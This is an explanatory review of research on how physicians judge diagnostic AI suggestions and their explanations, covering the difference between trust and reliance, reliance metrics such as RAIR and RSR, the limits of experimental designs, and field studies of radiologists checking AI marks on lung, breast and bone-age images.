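# How Physicians Use AI Explanations to Resolve Disagreement and Calibrate Trust in Diagnosis

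## What a physician sees from a diagnostic AI, and what trust and reliance mean

A diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's images, test results or written history and returns a suggestion about the diagnosis, such as a marked spot on a scan, the probability of a disease or a ranked list of conditions. The physician still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it. To help her judge the suggestion, many systems add an explanation, which is anything that indicates why the model made the suggestion or what evidence supports it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, 88 of them on diagnosis, and found conflicting results on whether explanations and confidence displays reliably lead to appropriate use.

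Suppose a radiologist is reading a chest CT from an emergency department, looking for pneumonia in a patient with a cough. She sees no nodule (a small spot in the lung, often harmless, sometimes an early cancer). The AI marks one in the right upper lobe and lists it as solid and 7 mm across.

To decide which, she needs to know what the marked spot is, and many things in a lung resemble a nodule. *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* (van den Berk, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) shows AI marks that turned out to be part of a pneumonia, a plug of mucus in a widened airway and a thickened fold of the lung's lining. It would also help to know how often the AI's marks are right in patients like this one. The same team retrospectively ran an academic nodule detector on 870 scans from the emergency department of a Dutch university hospital. The software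 made 1,862 marks, and at least two of three chest radiologists confirmed 104 of them (5.6%) as nodules needing follow-up. The emergency radiologists, who had read the scans without the AI, had reported 59 such nodules, of which the panel confirmed 18. The AI therefore found nearly six times as many confirmed nodules as the emergency radiologists did.

Those odds vary by setting. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, radiologists agreed with the AI on half (136) of the 272 scans it marked positive, although that study counted whole scans, not single marks. Disagreement was also common with a newer commercial tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found that the two differed over a nodule that could affect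 the patient's management in 52.3% of them. A senior radiologist who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the original report in all but two scans. However, the reviewer could see the report while judging, and the report served as the reference standard, so the 52.3% is a better measure of disagreement than of AI error.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* cites an earlier finding that radiologists missed 15% of lung cancers on screening CT. In half of those misses the radiologist did not detect the cancer, in 35% it was not visible on the scan, and in the rest the radiologist saw it but did not judge it to be cancer. Small nodules close to blood vessels are especially easy to overlook.

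These figures are all averages. An explanation is meant to help the radiologist judge how well they apply to the patient whose scan she is reading.

### The forms an explanation takes

The simplest form is a confidence score, such as "87%", which shows how strongly the model favours its suggestion. The score gives no reason for the suggestion, and suggestions scored at 87% may not be right 87 times in 100.

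A heatmap is a colour overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the output. A marked region is an outline or box showing where the supposed finding lies. Neither establishes what is there, so a radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and still not know whether it is a nodule or a vessel in cross-section.

Some systems retrieve images that the model rates as similar to the current case, usually from earlier patients with a known diagnosis. The model may match scans on features that have no medical importance, and a physician cannot tell from the images alone whether it has done so.

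An explanation may instead list the clinical features that counted towards the suggestion, such as a diameter, a spiculated (spiky) edge or a history of smoking. The physician still has to check whether these findings are present in this patient and deserve the weight the model gave them.

Language models produce a written rationale, which is an argument from the findings to a diagnosis. The rationale gives one possible justification for the diagnosis, but the argument may be unsound, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fluent writing can make these problems easy to miss. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, reports that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic.

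Cited sources, such as a guideline or a trial, show what published support exists for a claim. Someone still has to check that the source supports the claim and covers patients like the one at hand. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which concerned care plans rather than diagnosis, clinicians preferred comparisons based on identifiable studies, relevant patient populations or patterns from similar cases over broad recommendations.

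Real products mix these forms. The Dutch nodule detector supplied a mark together with the nodule's type, estimated diameter and volume.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is the physician's behaviour in response to the advice, which an observer can record directly as adopting or overriding it.

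Trust and reliance can occur separately. After a week of false marks, the radiologist may distrust the nodule detector but still order a follow-up scan when it marks a spot, because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary CT. Or she may trust the tool in general but dismiss this mark as a vessel.

Trust and reliance are related, but fairly loosely. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people's trust scores correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Participants who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations from the same data but calls the questionnaire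 score "subjective reliance". In medicine, trust is usually measured by self-report. Of the 57 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 compared trust with how well the AI performed. Most published findings about clinicians' trust therefore describe what clinicians reported, and may not apply to what the same people do when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

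Over-reliance is adopting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding advice that is right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses much the same definitions in a review of 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the general theory of reliance comes largely from studies of people without expertise in the task, and applying it to physicians requires separate evidence.

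Trust calibration is the match between how much a physician trusts or relies on the AI and how often it is right. The two can match overall but not in individual cases. If the AI marks 180 possible nodules and ten are real, roughly the Dutch proportion, a radiologist who acts on ten marks accepts them at a rate that matches the AI's accuracy. But if all ten are false, she has ordered ten useless follow-up scans and missed every real nodule.

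A physician's calibration about herself, by contrast, is how well her confidence matches her own accuracy. If she is 95% sure that a lung is clear but is right in 80% of such readings, she is overconfident, whether or not she uses an AI. Both kinds of calibration matter when she and the AI disagree. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that the best strategy is to go with whichever is more likely to be correct. This requires estimating how likely each is to be correct, and they warn that poor estimates of relative accuracy can lower the pair's performance.

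### Explaining the model and giving evidence about the patient

Suppose the nodule detector adds an explanation that the spot is suspicious because its edge is spiculated. The explanation is faithful if the edge drove the output, and plausible if the radiologist finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated these properties and called it dangerous to confuse them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is right.

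An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented example. A program highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better because the wrong answers come with implausible reasons, even though the highlights never reflect how the program reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment of an explanation measures only its plausibility. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task.

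The problem worsened with language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train these models makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default, and noted that researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness. Later papers raise the same concern in medicine. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can create misplaced confidence, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's step-by-step reasoning can be mistaken for clinical reasoning while leading the clinician away from the evidence about her patient.

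Even a perfectly faithful explanation, though, is about the model. A radiologist may learn that the output depended mostly on certain pixels and still be unsure whether they show a nodule. Evidence about the patient includes the spot's absence from last year's scan, or its round shape in all three viewing planes, since a vessel would look like a tube in at least one. She can check this evidence herself, and it bears on the diagnosis however the software arrived at its mark. Some explanations both describe the model and help her find evidence about the patient. A box around a spot reveals little about how the model works, but it shows her where to look.

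Fok and Weld base a general claim on this difference. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. In their main example, a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must believe it or solve the maze alone. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following it. Medical explanations seldom allow such a check. A heatmap can occasionally expose a gross fault, as when a lung cancer model highlights an artifact outside the lung. More often the model errs for a credible reason, so the explanation looks fine. The model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the physician may reject a correct answer.

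In support, they tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. The human and the AI together beat either one alone in all five results where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, a confidence score without an explanation had achieved the same. For diagnosis, the claim is a good hypothesis but not yet established, because only one of the 29 tasks was clinical (the treatment of sepsis) and the researchers who made the claim also classified which explanations allowed verification.

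A third sort of information is evidence about the tool. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that the case for using a medical AI rests on well-designed clinical studies of its effects, and that measured performance, not explainability, shows where it tends to err. For the radiologist, the 5.6% is this sort of information.

### Four combinations of right and wrong

A physician's diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion can be right or wrong, and so can the suggestion. Each of the four combinations can end well or badly.

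| Physician's own reading | AI's suggestion | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | She keeps her answer, perhaps with more confidence | She second-guesses herself and changes it |
| Wrong | Right | She adopts the AI's answer | She overrides it (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | She keeps her own answer | She adopts the AI's answer (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | She doubts both answers and finds the right one | The patient gets a wrong diagnosis, which may look confirmed if the two agree |

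The radiologist and the nodule detector disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance only in disagreements of this kind. When both gave the same answer from the start, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people end with the correct answer when only the AI was right at first, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they do so when only they were right at first.

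Cases where the physician and the AI agree still matter for patients. On the 35 Dutch scans where the emergency radiologist had reported a nodule needing follow-up, the expert panel confirmed 24 nodules, but the AI had marked only 16 of them. A radiologist who overlooks one of the other eight gets no warning from the AI and may take the absence of a mark as reassurance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. When many diagnoses are possible, the physician and the AI can also give different wrong answers, so choosing between them cannot produce the right one.

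The table grades decisions by their outcomes, which Fok and Weld consider unfair. It is sensible to follow an adviser who is almost always right, but the table would count this as over-reliance whenever the adviser turned out to be wrong. They prefer to grade the strategy, that is, whether the person deferred when the AI was more likely to be right.

People who add explanations to diagnostic AI hope they will persuade a radiologist to change her mind when she has missed a real nodule, but also help her spot the AI's mistake and keep her own reading when it has marked a plug of mucus. These aims conflict if an explanation only makes the AI more convincing, because she then becomes more likely to accept its mistakes as well as its correct marks.

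General research on AI advice gives reason to worry about that trade. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more of the good advice (higher RAIR) than explanations that listed features did, and to give up more of their own correct answers (lower RSR) than no explanation did. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations gave small overall gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Strong and colleagues counted 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty featured prominently. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats added mental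 effort or led to over-reliance, so at least seven reported both.

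## How studies measure whether physicians rely on AI appropriately

To tell whether a physician relied on an AI, researchers need to know what she would have decided without it. In the usual experiment, she therefore records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, then keeps her diagnosis or changes it. Schemmer and colleagues borrowed this design from psychological research on how people take advice from one another.

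Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, tested 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China, from trainees to chief physicians. Each clinician listened to voice recordings of 25 people and sorted them into seven categories (six kinds of voice disorder, or healthy). One to two weeks later, the clinicians reviewed the same cases while seeing their first answers and a card with the category and short rationale given by an AI built on the language model Qwen3-Omni. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% over 800 paired answers. The clinicians changed 99 answers from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, a net gain of 56 correct answers. No comparison group reconsidered the cases without the AI, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

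Most earlier studies skipped the first answer. They reported how often people went along with right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Those percentages also count cases in which a physician already agreed with the AI, which RAIR and RSR leave out:

**RAIR** = cases in which she was first wrong, the AI was right and she adopted its answer ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the AI was right

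**RSR** = cases in which she was first right, the AI was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong

The denominators include only cases in which exactly one of the two initial answers, the physician's or the AI's, was right. In other cases, choosing between the two answers can't change whether her final diagnosis is right. Counting cases in which both were right would raise the two rates just because those cases were easy.

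Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone, because a physician who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

### Two physicians with the same accuracy

Suppose two physicians read the same 200 cases, and both are initially right in the same 140. The AI is right in 45 of the 60 cases they got wrong, and wrong in 20 of the 140 they got right. That leaves 120 cases in which the physicians and the AI are all right, and 15 in which they are all wrong. For simplicity, assume that the physicians stay right in those 120 cases and wrong in those 15.

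| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, AI right (45 cases) | Adopts the AI's answer in 36 (RAIR 80%) | Adopts it in 27 (RAIR 60%) |
| Physician first right, AI wrong (20 cases) | Keeps her answer in 8 (RSR 40%) | Keeps it in 17 (RSR 85%) |
| Both right (120 cases) | 120 correct | 120 correct |
| Both wrong (15 cases) | 0 correct | 0 correct |
| Final score | 164 of 200 (82%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

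A study that reported only average accuracy would show both physicians improving from 70% to 82% with the AI. But on the AI's advice, A corrected 36 of her own mistakes and made 12 new ones, while B corrected 27 and made three, so each had a net gain of 24 correct diagnoses. A would have diagnosed those 12 patients correctly without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues consider it ethically important whether a person gave up the right answer because of the AI's advice or could not have found it anyway.

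The difference also matters if the AI gets worse. Say both physicians move to a hospital where the AI is right in only 25 of the 60 cases they get wrong, and wrong in 40 of the 140 they get right. If their habits stay the same, A scores 136, below the 140 she gets alone, and B scores 149.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she tells good advice from bad. This distinction helps explain why two such different physicians tied. In the first hospital, the AI was right in 45 of the 65 disagreements. A followed it in 48 of them. Picking 48 at random would have given her an expected RAIR of about 74% and an RSR of about 26%, so her judgment added fairly little. B followed the AI in 30 disagreements, and picking 30 at random would have given her an expected RAIR of about 46% and an RSR of about 54%. She was much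 better than A at spotting the AI's mistakes, but she overrode it too often. An explanation that exposed errors would help A most, while B might gain more from learning how accurate the AI is.

Perfect reliance would mean adopting all 45 right suggestions and rejecting all 20 wrong ones, for a score of 185 out of 200 (92.5%). No physician should expect to reach that, because she would have to know who was right in every disagreement. The fairer benchmark in the 2024 framework is the result a rational decision-maker could expect on the same task.

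### The AI alone as a yardstick

Both physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have scored 165 (82.5%), one more than either of them. Schemmer and colleagues set a strict standard here. They call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Provided that nothing changes in the cases where the two agree, the person with the AI beats the AI alone when

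RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is the number of cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and CA the number in which the person was first wrong and the AI right. The left side counts the AI errors that the physician catches, and the right side counts the correct suggestions that she turns down. For A this is 8 against 9, and for B it is 17 against 18.

Real physicians often fall further short of this standard. In the study by Hou and colleagues, clinicians were right 56.8% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI itself was right for 72% of the 195 people from whom the researchers drew the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar gap in a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it,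 while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit, so it cannot show whether they rejected good advice or never obtained it.

Many studies cannot show whether clinicians using AI do better than the AI alone, because they do not report the AI's own results. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone.

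How much a physician using AI could outperform the AI alone depends on whether the two make mistakes in the same cases. In the earlier example, the physician is right in 140 of 200 cases and the AI in 165. Perfect reliance would give 165 correct diagnoses if all 35 of the AI's errors were among the physician's 60, and 200 if none were. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI, and that current reporting standards do not appear to require data on this overlap. Without those data, a disappointing result could reflect either poor reliance or a lack of room for improvement.

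### What questionnaires about trust miss

Physician A might well give the AI a higher trust score than Physician B would, but no one could tell from that score that she also accepts most of the AI's mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues found such a gap between attitude and behaviour in a 2023 experiment outside medicine. They asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a text classifier, and half of the participants also saw which words had influenced its answer. With these explanations, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR did not change measurably (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so the questionnaire alone would not have shown any effect of the explanations. Across participants, higher trust went with a higher RAIR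 and a lower RSR, so raising trust may help when the AI is right and the person is wrong, and hurt when the person is right and the AI is wrong.

In medicine, studies measure trust in many different ways. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that explanations could increase or decrease it, depending on the explanation. The studies used interviews or rating scales of five, six, seven or ten points, and one used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a stand-in for trust. The samples ranged from two physicians to 295, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.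 The studies concern older systems, but their main limitation has little to do with the technology. None of them tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, which matters because an increase is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the AI too little to begin with.

The 2026 review by Strong and colleagues covers more recent work and finds much the same gap. Of its 57 studies that measured trust, 28 reported that trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI went up, and only 11 reported calibrated trust. Even 11 may be too high, because at least five of those studies did not use a measure of calibration and must have relied on other evidence, such as better diagnostic accuracy. Strong and colleagues recommend that studies collect trust ratings, observed behaviour and a measure that links reliance to whether the AI was right, at different error rates and under time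 pressure.

### Where experiments differ from practice

To study over-reliance, researchers have to give physicians some wrong advice, and many give far more of it than a working system would. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those 12, but the review notes that the simulated AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. In another trial the review covers, researchers planted errors in three of six written cases.

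Frequent AI errors could distort the results in either direction. Readers may grow suspicious and catch more mistakes than they would at work, where a long run of good advice can make them less watchful. Frequent errors also make the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. With an RSR of 40%, physician A loses 12 correct diagnoses when the AI wrongly contradicts her 20 times, but only three when it does so five times.

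The choice of cases can also make the comparison with the AI alone misleading. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. On those reviews, the participants who saw explanations scored 56.3% and the classifier scored 50%. On ordinary reviews, the classifier would almost certainly have been more accurate than the participants.

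A test set may contain too many cases of disease as well as too much bad advice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for calling something abnormal when an AI has selected exams that are more likely to show cancer for them to read. Adding extra cancers to a test set could cause the same shift.

When a study's AI makes errors at a realistic rate, each physician sees very few wrong suggestions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with simulated AI results, of which 12 were wrong. Even fewer can count towards a radiologist's RSR, because it includes only the cases she would have read correctly alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) calculated RAIR and RSR for 46 physicians in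 *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, and only 48 of 736 decisions counted towards RSR, about one per physician.

Even 20 cases are too few to measure one physician's habits precisely. If A keeps her answer in 8 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the AI were wrong in a realistic 5% of cases and A were right in 70% of those, she would have to read about 570 cases to get 20 that count. Researchers therefore pool the answers of many physicians, but this introduces a bias. Accurate physicians contribute more of the cases that count towards RSR, and less accurate ones contribute more of those that count towards RAIR, so the two pooled rates partly describe different people.

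In most experiments, clinicians also have no patient to question or examine. Hou and colleagues gave their clinicians the same recordings, background information and acoustic measurements that the model received. In a clinic, they could have asked further questions and looked at the larynx. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that clinicians may draw on insights that an algorithm does not include. In practice, these insights could help them reject wrong advice. An experiment that withholds such information may therefore underestimate RSR and overstate how well the AI performs relative to physicians. But physicians in a busy clinic also have less time to check a suggestion, so they could perform worse there than in the experiment.

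The two-answer design changes the task, because a physician who has already committed to a diagnosis may examine the AI's suggestion more critically or cling to her first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment, and they describe their measures as an approximation of real behaviour.

### Repeated exposure

Physicians may respond to an AI differently as they gain experience with it. They may stop checking a tool that has usually been right, ignore one that has raised too many false alarms (alert fatigue), or learn where it tends to fail. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

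They propose measuring four effects, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that in week ten of a trial, radiologists who have never had the AI read 80% of scans correctly. The score is 86% for those who first receive it that week, 83% for those who have had it from the start, and 77% for those who had it from the start but have just lost it.

The immediate effect of the AI is the gain on first use, here 6 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-standing and first-time users, here a loss of 3 points. The two add up to the global effect, a gain of 3 points, which compares having the AI throughout with never having it. The skilling effect compares radiologists who have just lost the AI with those who never had it, and here it is a loss of 3 points, which suggests that their unaided reading has deteriorated. A trial that reported only the global effect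 would show a modest benefit, but not that the initial gain shrank or that unaided reading got worse.

Common trial designs cannot separate these effects. If researchers decide at random for each scan whether to show the AI, a radiologist's unaided readings already reflect what she has learned or forgotten on the aided ones. If they give some radiologists the AI throughout and others none, they can measure the global effect efficiently but not its parts. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest adding groups that gain or lose the AI at staggered times. This takes more clinicians and gives noisier estimates of the global effect. Their mathematics covers only algorithms that do not change and that recommend a single decision. This excludes many language models, although Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concerns to apply to them.

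Early evidence is mixed on whether using AI improves or weakens clinicians' own performance. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in real clinics, clinicians with an AI that flagged possible errors came to make fewer common mistakes even before it alerted them. But *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. That study compared two three-month periods without randomization, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

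Neither result shows whether clinicians became better at telling right advice from wrong. To find out, researchers would have to measure RAIR and RSR in the same clinicians over months of use. A falling RSR would suggest growing over-reliance, and a falling RAIR would suggest that clinicians were ignoring correct AI advice more often.

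## How physicians check an AI result against the evidence

Comparing a physician's first and final answers shows whether the AI changed her mind, but not what she did in between. She may have gone back to the scan, read the explanation, or just deferred to the AI. To find out, some researchers have watched physicians at work, and others have recorded where they looked.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours in three departments, took notes on over 1,000 cases with and without AI, and held 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool based on neural networks, and none of the tools explained its results. The radiologists formed their own view before opening the AI's result. In all three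 departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's view in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes marking suspected masses and calcium deposits | An age in years and months, rated normal or abnormal |
| Images available for checking | CT in many thin slices, often with earlier scans | Eight mammogram views, often with earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and an atlas of standard images |
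| Radiologist's uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High, especially about finding every nodule | High, especially about whether a finding was cancer | Fairly low |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot, then adopted or overrode the result | Glanced at the mark and dismissed it | Looked at the same images again and kept her own answer |

These tools are now old, but radiologists still receive marks without reasons, as with the Dutch nodule detector.

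### Examining an unexpected mark on a lung scan

When a lung radiologist clicked an icon, the display jumped to the first spot the AI had circled. Sometimes the AI had left out a nodule she had found, but more often it had marked a spot she had not reported. She zoomed in on that spot and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to examine the tissue around it. She adjusted the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and opened earlier scans to see whether it had changed. Then she accepted the AI's result, overrode it or combined it with her own.

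The radiologists used much the same checks on spots they found without the AI, and none of these checks required knowing why the AI had marked a spot. They followed a suspicious spot from slice to slice, because a blood vessel continues along a path while a nodule ends abruptly. Adjusting the contrast helped one radiologist decide that a doubtful spot was a vessel. Another found a 3 mm nodule and confidently called it benign because it had been the same size five years earlier.

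In one case, the AI marked three suspected nodules that a radiologist, Dr. T, had not reported. Puzzled, he examined each mark, overruled one and added the other two to his findings. Another radiologist looked quickly at two unexpected marks and rejected both because they were normal parts of the bone that can resemble nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the ways experts relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge. Radiologists who examine a mark are using these practices whether they then accept or overrule it.

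Lebovitz and colleagues did not establish which marks were real nodules. Dr. T's two additions may have been early cancers or may have led to needless follow-up scans. The researchers can therefore show that radiologists checked carefully, but they cannot calculate RAIR or RSR or say whether the checking improved trust calibration.

How useful an unexpected AI mark is depends partly on why the radiologist did not report the spot. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* describes two perceptual errors that can cause a radiologist to miss disease. She may never look at the affected area, or she may look at it without recognising the abnormality. In the first case, the mark directs her to evidence she has not seen. In the second, it gives her a reason to look again, but she may repeat her mistake. If she had already recognised the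 spot and correctly judged it harmless, the mark adds little.

The lung radiologists checked much less when the AI agreed with them. They moved on quickly to the final report, often with more confidence. One described her reaction when neither she nor the AI saw any nodules as "okay, we're good!" If both had missed the same nodule, their agreement would have ended the search too early.

### Conflicting accounts of the lung department

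*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, covers 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnostic decisions, about a third of them made with AI. Lebovitz wrote that when the AI disagreed with them, both the lung and the breast radiologists briefly reconsidered their readings but rarely changed them in any meaningful way. They usually concluded that the AI's extra marks were false alarms. The 2022 paper instead reports that lung radiologists regularly updated their opinions after examining the AI's results.

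The later paper is based on a longer period of observation, which may explain part of the difference. It also defines use of an AI result broadly, including results that a radiologist examined and rejected. But it is still hard to reconcile "rarely" changing a diagnosis with "regularly" changing one, and neither paper reports how many marks the lung radiologists accepted. The evidence that they examined unexpected marks is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so often changed their diagnoses.

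They may also have checked more carefully in front of an audience. Many of the radiologists were teaching trainees and explained their reasoning aloud, which helped the researchers follow it. One lung radiologist in the 2019 paper thought she would notice a finding when taking her time and teaching students, but was less sure she would when trying to get through as many scans as possible.

### Dismissed marks and unexplained bone ages

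The breast radiologists usually only glanced at the AI's marks. They dismissed marks on areas they had already judged normal, such as scars or calcium deposits that had not changed for years. "I blow so many things off," one said. Some thought the AI could help find tiny calcium deposits in dense breast tissue, but it also marked many harmless ones.

A radiologist who quickly dismisses a mark is not necessarily under-relying on the AI. If they have already examined the spot and correctly judged it harmless, a second inspection wastes time. The study could not measure how often the dismissed marks were correct.

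The breast radiologists also kept their own view when they were worried about an area that the AI had not marked. One explained that she could not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had not marked the area. In another case, a radiologist had called a patient back for more images of an unmarked area, which a colleague then judged benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient a second visit, but without long-term follow-up no one could be sure that the AI was right.

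Bone-age readings posed a different problem. Doctors use bone age to investigate delayed growth or puberty and to help decide on hormone treatment. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas containing one standard image for each year of age, then judges whether the result is normal for the child. The AI gave more precise ages, such as 11 years 8 months, and entered them in the report automatically.

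The radiologists could not tell how the AI had estimated bone age in months. In one case, Dr. D put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9 years, but the AI put it close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the atlas to find out why, but saw nothing new and kept her own answer. Unlike Dr. T, she had no other slices to scroll through and no marked spot to examine.

Radiologists who ignored the AI's number could often still reach the same diagnosis. In a case from the 2019 paper, a radiologist chose a bone age of 19 years for an 18-year-old patient while the AI gave 17 years 4 months, but both results counted as normal. Lebovitz and colleagues note that in published tests, the AI and children's radiologists agreed over 95% of the time on whether a bone age was normal or abnormal.

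Some radiologists let the AI influence them. Lebovitz reports that the radiologists corrected its bone age in more than 68% of cases, by anywhere from one month to two and a half years. A small correction may reflect only a preference for whole years, and a radiologist could move towards the AI's answer without adopting it fully. One accepted an extra two months because the difference was too small to matter. Another began reporting ages in years and months on her own because the AI did. These radiologists did not find out whether the AI's greater precision meant anything.

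### Why did the lung radiologists check more?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why some radiologists examined AI results more thoroughly than others: whether the AI could reduce their uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much they could learn from the available images. The radiologists' opinion of the tool also mattered, because they had little reason to spend time on marks they expected to be useless.

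Time pressure was strongest in the breast department. Each radiologist typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent an average of less than three minutes on each case. One extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. A senior breast radiologist said in the 2019 paper that she did not always open the AI's results: "when I'm in a rush, I don't always hit it."

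Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though. The lung radiologists also had heavy workloads but thought the checks were worth the time. Dr. D took time to investigate the disagreement over bone age but found no further evidence in the X-ray or atlas.

The AI tools also created work by producing a result for every case. Radiologists at the hospital usually consulted a colleague only when they were particularly unsure, but the AI's results could conflict with their judgment even on cases they considered simple. To keep up, they would have had to decide quickly which disagreements deserved attention, and the unexplained marks gave them little help.

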